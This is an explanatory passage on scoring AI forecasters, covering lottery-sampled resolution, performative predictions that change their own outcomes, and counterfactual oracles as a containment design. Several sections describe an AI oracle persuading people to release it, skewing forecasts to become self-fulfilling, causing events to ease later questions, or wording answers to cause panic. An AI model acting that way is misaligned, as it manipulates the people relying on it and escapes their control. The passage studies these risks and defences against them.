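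Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gives war a 90% chance and peace a 10% chance is consistent, even if war is very unlikely. Earlier work found that more consistent models tend to forecast better, but it could only compare them on questions with known answers.

After training, the model's stated confidence was also a better guide to whether its answers were right on some tests unrelated to forecasting, which covered factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. This suggests that the model had learned something general about its own uncertainty. That might help with distant questions too, although better calibration on recalled facts is different from knowledge of how fast ice sheets melt.

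Human forecasters face the same limit. A 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could check only 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on those questions, which gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts about the long-term threats.

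### Drawing expensive questions by lot

When answers exist but finding them all would cost too much, a developer can raise r above zero by paying to find the answers to a random sample of questions. Suppose she wants a model to forecast the results of 1,000 archive searches, at $100 each, and 1,000 replications of scientific studies, at $10,000 each. Finding every answer would cost $10.1 million, but she has $550,000.

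She should write all 2,000 questions before anyone knows the answers, then decide what fraction r of each kind to draw. If v is the average squared loss on a question and c is its cost, sampling adds noise in proportion to v/r and costs cr per question on average. For a fixed budget, the noise is smallest when r is proportional to the square root of v/c. If losses are similar for both kinds of question, she should draw archive searches at ten times the rate of replications, because they cost a hundredth as much. Her budget then covers half of the archive searches and 5% of the replications.

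She multiplies the loss on each archive search by 2 and on each replication by 20. The 500 searches then have a total weight of 1,000, and so do the 50 replications, as they would if every question had resolved. As with the roofer's customers, she must find an answer to every question she draws. The prompts also mustn't reveal which questions she drew. If her staff polished the wording of only the questions they were going to resolve, the model could learn to forecast carefully on those and carelessly on the rest.

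Fifty replications are too few to teach a model much. In the earlier example of choosing between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, it took about 340 questions to distinguish the better forecast from noise, and giving some questions a weight of 20 makes the updates noisier still. The sample would be more useful for testing whether the model's skill carries over from cheap questions. If the model gives the replications an average 70% chance of success and is well calibrated, about 35 of the 50 should succeed, give or take six. The test would probably detect forecasts that were 20 percentage points too high, but not ones that were 5 points too high.

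Holzmeister and colleagues used this design with human traders in their decision market for replications. Nobody seems to have used it to train a language model. Chandak and colleagues relied on answers that newspapers had already published, and used neither a lottery nor weights.

A lottery can also help with some counterfactual questions, but only if it takes place before the decision. A hospital that assigns two drugs at random will learn how patients do on each, and can score forecasts about both. It still won't learn how any one patient would have done on the other drug. No one can find out the sea level in 2150 now, whatever they spend. A developer can only add a question about sea level in 2030, and hope that a model that gets it right does so for reasons that will still apply in 2150.

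## Predictions that change their own outcomes

In the cases so far, a forecast could affect whether a question resolved or which action somebody took, but it had no further effect on the answer once somebody had taken the action. Some forecasts do change the answer. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, the bank's customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and it can make a proper scoring rule reward misleading forecasts even when every question resolves.

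### A theatre that might close

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that the local theatre will close this year. A gloomy forecast puts people off buying season tickets, so the true probability depends on the forecast:

f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p.

A forecast of 0 leaves a 22.5% chance of closure, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 47.5%. Only a forecast of 0.3 equals the probability that results from it. A forecast with this property, f(p) = p, is called a *fixed point*. It is the natural standard of honesty here, because the forecaster still believes the number after allowing for its effect on readers.

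Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is

-(p - f(p))^2 - f(p)(1 - f(p)).

This is the usual formula with f(p) in place of q. The second term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and unlike an ordinary forecaster, this one can change it.

| Report | Chance that the theatre closes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32.5% | -0.225 |
| 0.3 | 30% | -0.21 |
| 0.2 | 27.5% | -0.205 |
| 0.1 | 25% | -0.21 |
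| 0 | 22.5% | -0.225 |

Her best report is 0.2, although she knows the chance will then be 27.5%. Compared with reporting 0.3, she loses 0.006 through inaccuracy and gains 0.011 because the theatre's survival is easier to predict.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies forecasts that pull the true probability toward themselves in this way. Under any strictly proper rule, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, unless the original probability was 0, 1/2 or 1. A stronger pull increases the exaggeration. If f(p) were 0.18 + 0.4p, the fixed point would still be 0.3, but the best report would be 0, even though the chance of closure would then be 18%.

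When a higher forecast makes the event less likely, the forecaster exaggerates in the other direction. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear it may be jammed, and f(p) = 0.45 - 0.5p. The fixed point is again 0.3, but the best report is 0.35. The higher report keeps more drivers away and cuts the chance of a jam to 27.5%.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

For any best report strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score must be zero. Under the quadratic rule, this gives

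p - f(p) = f'(p)(p - 1/2),

where f' is the slope of f. For the theatre, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (0.2 - 0.5) = -0.075, which is the gap between 20% and 27.5%. The gap disappears only if the report is exactly one half or a small change in it would have no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a general version. If chance picks a smooth f, then under mild conditions the probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best report is zero.

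They also bound the gap. Let L be the most that f can move per unit change in the report, and let d be the best report's distance from one half. Under the quadratic rule, the best report differs from the probability it brings about by at most Ld, which is at most L/2. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report is within Ld/(1 - L) of it. The theatre example reaches both limits, with Ld = 0.075 and Ld/(1 - L) = 0.1.

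Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible answers, using 948 randomly generated linear relationships between forecast and outcome. The Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy models, and nobody seems to have measured f for a real forecaster.

A different scoring rule can shrink the gap for yes/no questions, but it has to penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. One suitable family has penalties that grow exponentially with p. To keep the gap below one percentage point when L is 0.25, a rule from this family must penalize a small misreport at 2/3 about 65 times as heavily as the same misreport at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight limit on the gap has this kind of imbalance. With three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the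 gap arbitrarily small.

Several fixed points can exist at once, which creates another problem. In their bank-run example,

f(p) = p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. An honest forecaster expects the same quadratic score of -0.09 at 10% and at 90%, though the bank's customers would hardly be indifferent. She can do better still by misreporting. Her best report is 1, which makes the chance of a run 94.6% and earns her -0.054. The best she can do while keeping the bank fairly safe is about -0.078.

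### Conditional forecasts and repeated training

Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain, so no forecast can be right. Under the quadratic rule the best report is 0.5, even though officials then don't impose distancing and the wave is certain.

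They propose asking for two forecasts, one if officials impose distancing and one if they don't. The correct answers are 0 and 1, whatever anyone publishes. This works when the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome, which is plausible for a single official decision but less so when thousands of people are choosing whether to buy theatre tickets. Conditional forecasts also reintroduce a problem found in decision markets, where the forecaster may have an incentive to steer officials toward whichever action has the more predictable result. Zero-sum scores can remove that incentive if the forecasters have the same information.

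Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecast for 20 similar theatres. If a share s of them close, the penalty is

(p - s)^2 - s(1 - s)/19.

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the number of closures, so the average penalty is exactly (p - f(p))^2. A forecaster therefore does best at a fixed point. If she forecasts 0.3 and eight theatres close, the penalty is -0.0026, which is a bonus. The method needs at least two outcomes that respond to the forecast in the same way, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank.

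Ordinary training can also lead to fixed points. Suppose a developer publishes a model's forecasts, records what happens, and retrains the model to match the record. If the model first gives many similar theatres a 50% chance of closing, 35% of them close. The retrained model forecasts 35%, then about 31%, and its forecasts approach 30%. Each round treats the recorded outcomes as given, so training doesn't reward the model for making them more predictable. For the bank, this process ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above, regardless of the score.

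Even if ordinary training doesn't reward influence, Hudson lists four other ways a model might come to use it. The model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever of many competing models scores best, even if it did so by influencing outcomes. A model trained only on past events might start using its influence once people act on its forecasts. Or developers might adopt a training method that doesn't work by small adjustments to parameters. Hudson built a reward for influence into his simulation, so it doesn't show how often such behavior would arise by accident.

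### Hiding a few answers

Another approach is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a *counterfactual oracle*, an oracle being an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw determines whether to hide the answer, with a small probability such as 1%.
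3. If the draw says to hide it, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

Let u be the chance that the theatre closes if nobody reads the forecast. Neither u nor the 1% depends on the oracle's report, so the oracle does best by reporting u. Likewise, the inspector did best by reporting honestly when the fruit importer opened crates at random.

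Armstrong and O'Rourke worried mainly that a very capable AI could write an answer that persuaded people to release it from confinement. Under their design, the oracle gets no reward for persuasion, because its reward is already zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

The design closely resembles a decision market with full support:

| Decision market | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|
| The company chooses between solar and wind | The organiser chooses between publishing and hiding the answer |
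| A random draw sometimes picks the worse-looking action | A random draw sometimes hides a useful answer |
| The organiser voids bets on actions not taken | The oracle gets no score for published answers |
| A price estimates the result if the company takes an action | An answer estimates the result if nobody reads it |
| Payments need weights of 1/d | Weights are optional, because the answer can't change the 1% |

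The closest match is Dynomight's plan to let bets stand only when a 20-sided die lands on 20. In both schemes, only forecasts for randomly chosen cases count. If the organiser never hid an answer, the oracle would earn zero whatever it answered, just as a forecaster would earn the same amount for any forecast about an action that nobody will ever take.

The oracle can't also earn a score for published answers, because that would bring back the reward for choosing the number with the most predictable effect. In a decision market, the company's choice of wind has the same effect whatever the forecast for wind was. But publishing 0.2 and publishing 0.9 are separate actions, because they affect readers differently.

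### The same idea in ordinary training

In a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai pointed out that a counterfactual oracle is a form of supervised learning, a standard method that adjusts a model to match known answers, or labels. The oracle keeps learning while in use, from episodes picked at random, and its own output can't have influenced the labels it learns from. "Hiding" an answer means choosing that episode for training.

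By this description, most of the forecasting models covered earlier already learn from forecasts that nobody read, because their developers used past events. But the questions they learn from are not drawn at random from those people are asking now.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed a related way to supervise a machine that makes more decisions than any person could review. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system has a very small chance of consulting a human before each action. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. For example, a program that trades assets might predict before each trade whether its supervisor would approve. One time in 1,000, the supervisor reviews the trade and her verdict becomes a label. Otherwise, the program acts on its prediction.

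*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the draw should stay unknown until the program has decided, as with the importer's crates. Christiano thinks most current systems don't need this much caution, but that it is a useful model for extreme cases.

### When the unread world is the wrong one

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people do read and use the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden from investors, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors could read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been with the forecast hidden, plus 60% of the forecast.

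The network's error fell to zero in the episodes where its forecasts were hidden and stayed well above zero in the others. If a company would have made 6 with no one reading the forecast, the network forecasts 6, and the company then makes 7.8 when the forecast is published. By the same formula, a perfectly trained network would have an average squared error of about 19 on published forecasts. A fixed-point forecast for that company would be 10.5, which would be correct, but largely because the forecast itself raised the company's earnings.

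A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for some questions but not others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask about future risks, we want answers that lead us to prevent what they predict. If an oracle gives a dam an 80% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, engineers can repair it. An investor deciding what to pay for a share needs to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast, so the oracle's answer is the wrong number for her. Christiano's version avoids this difficulty because the program needs to predict the supervisor's independent judgement.

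Some questions have no useful answer when the forecast is hidden unless somebody acts anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors try it only after reading a favorable forecast, the question never resolves when the forecast is hidden. The organiser therefore has to commit in advance to having doctors test the treatment in those cases too, even though she might not want to.

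### What hiding costs

Hiding the forecast about the dam could lead to deaths. Hiding forecasts less often reduces this risk but slows learning. At a hiding rate of 1%, collecting the roughly 340 scores in the earlier training example would take about 34,000 questions. Hudson makes the same point about random actions, which require very large amounts of training data when they are rare.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions in each hidden episode and adding up the scores. One hidden report with 100 forecasts provides 100 scores, though these are less informative than scores from 100 separate episodes if the outcomes are related. An organiser could also use the lottery only for questions where a missing answer does little harm. But the oracle must then generalize from harmless questions to dangerous ones, and it may be able to tell the two kinds apart.

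*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the model that the AI uses for planning. The AI works out which answer would score best in an imagined world where nobody reads it. People read every real answer, so none has to be withheld. But nobody observes the imagined world, so the answers can't be checked directly, and their accuracy depends on how well the AI's model describes that world.

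### Other forecasters and later questions

Hiding a forecast doesn't keep it from influencing the outcome if people can get the same forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might predict this and forecast what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

Separate organisations could cause the same problem unintentionally. Suppose two newspapers run copies of one oracle on the bank-run question, and each hides 1% of its answers, using its own random draw. With no forecast, a run has a 10% chance. If both oracles report 0.88, then whenever one newspaper hides its answer, readers have nearly always seen 0.88 in the other. The chance of a run is then about 88%, so neither oracle would score better by changing its report, and the forecast remains self-fulfilling.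 A commenter on Wei Dai's post raised this concern and noted that it arises only if the organisations fail to coordinate their draws. If one draw hid both answers, each oracle's best report would be 0.1. But every influential forecaster, including competitors, would have to use the shared draw.

A published answer receives no score, but it might still raise the oracle's later scores by making future questions easier. If a forecast causes a bank to fail this month, next month's question about whether it is open has an obvious answer. An oracle that maximized its total score over many months would have an incentive to cause the failure. The design therefore assumes that the oracle maximizes only its score in the current episode.

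Commenters on Wei Dai's post disagreed about how safe that assumption is. One described a training method that scrambles a model's parameters when it fails and otherwise leaves them alone. The models that last longest would be those whose answers make future questions easier. Wei Dai replied that the usual method, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in the current episode, should discourage such answers. Another commenter thought a model might still acquire a goal that extends to later episodes, because such a goal could be simpler to learn.

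The comment *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* raises a similar worry. It accepts that training doesn't reward self-fulfilling forecasts if nobody sees the training forecasts before they resolve, but objects that a superintelligent model could deduce that self-fulfilling forecasts exist without having met one in training. Christiano's random draw ensures that the model can't distinguish scored questions from the rest when it answers, but not that its answers affect readers harmlessly, since those effects never enter the score.

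This matters most when the oracle can choose its words. Two reports might give the same probability, one in neutral language and the other in words that would start a panic. In a hidden episode both earn the same score, so the oracle has no incentive to choose one over the other. Restricting the answer to a bare number removes most of that freedom. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, goes further by allowing only answers from a short list that people have judged safe. But people read the answer before the oracle is scored, so the oracle can still gain by choosing an answer that comes true because people read it.
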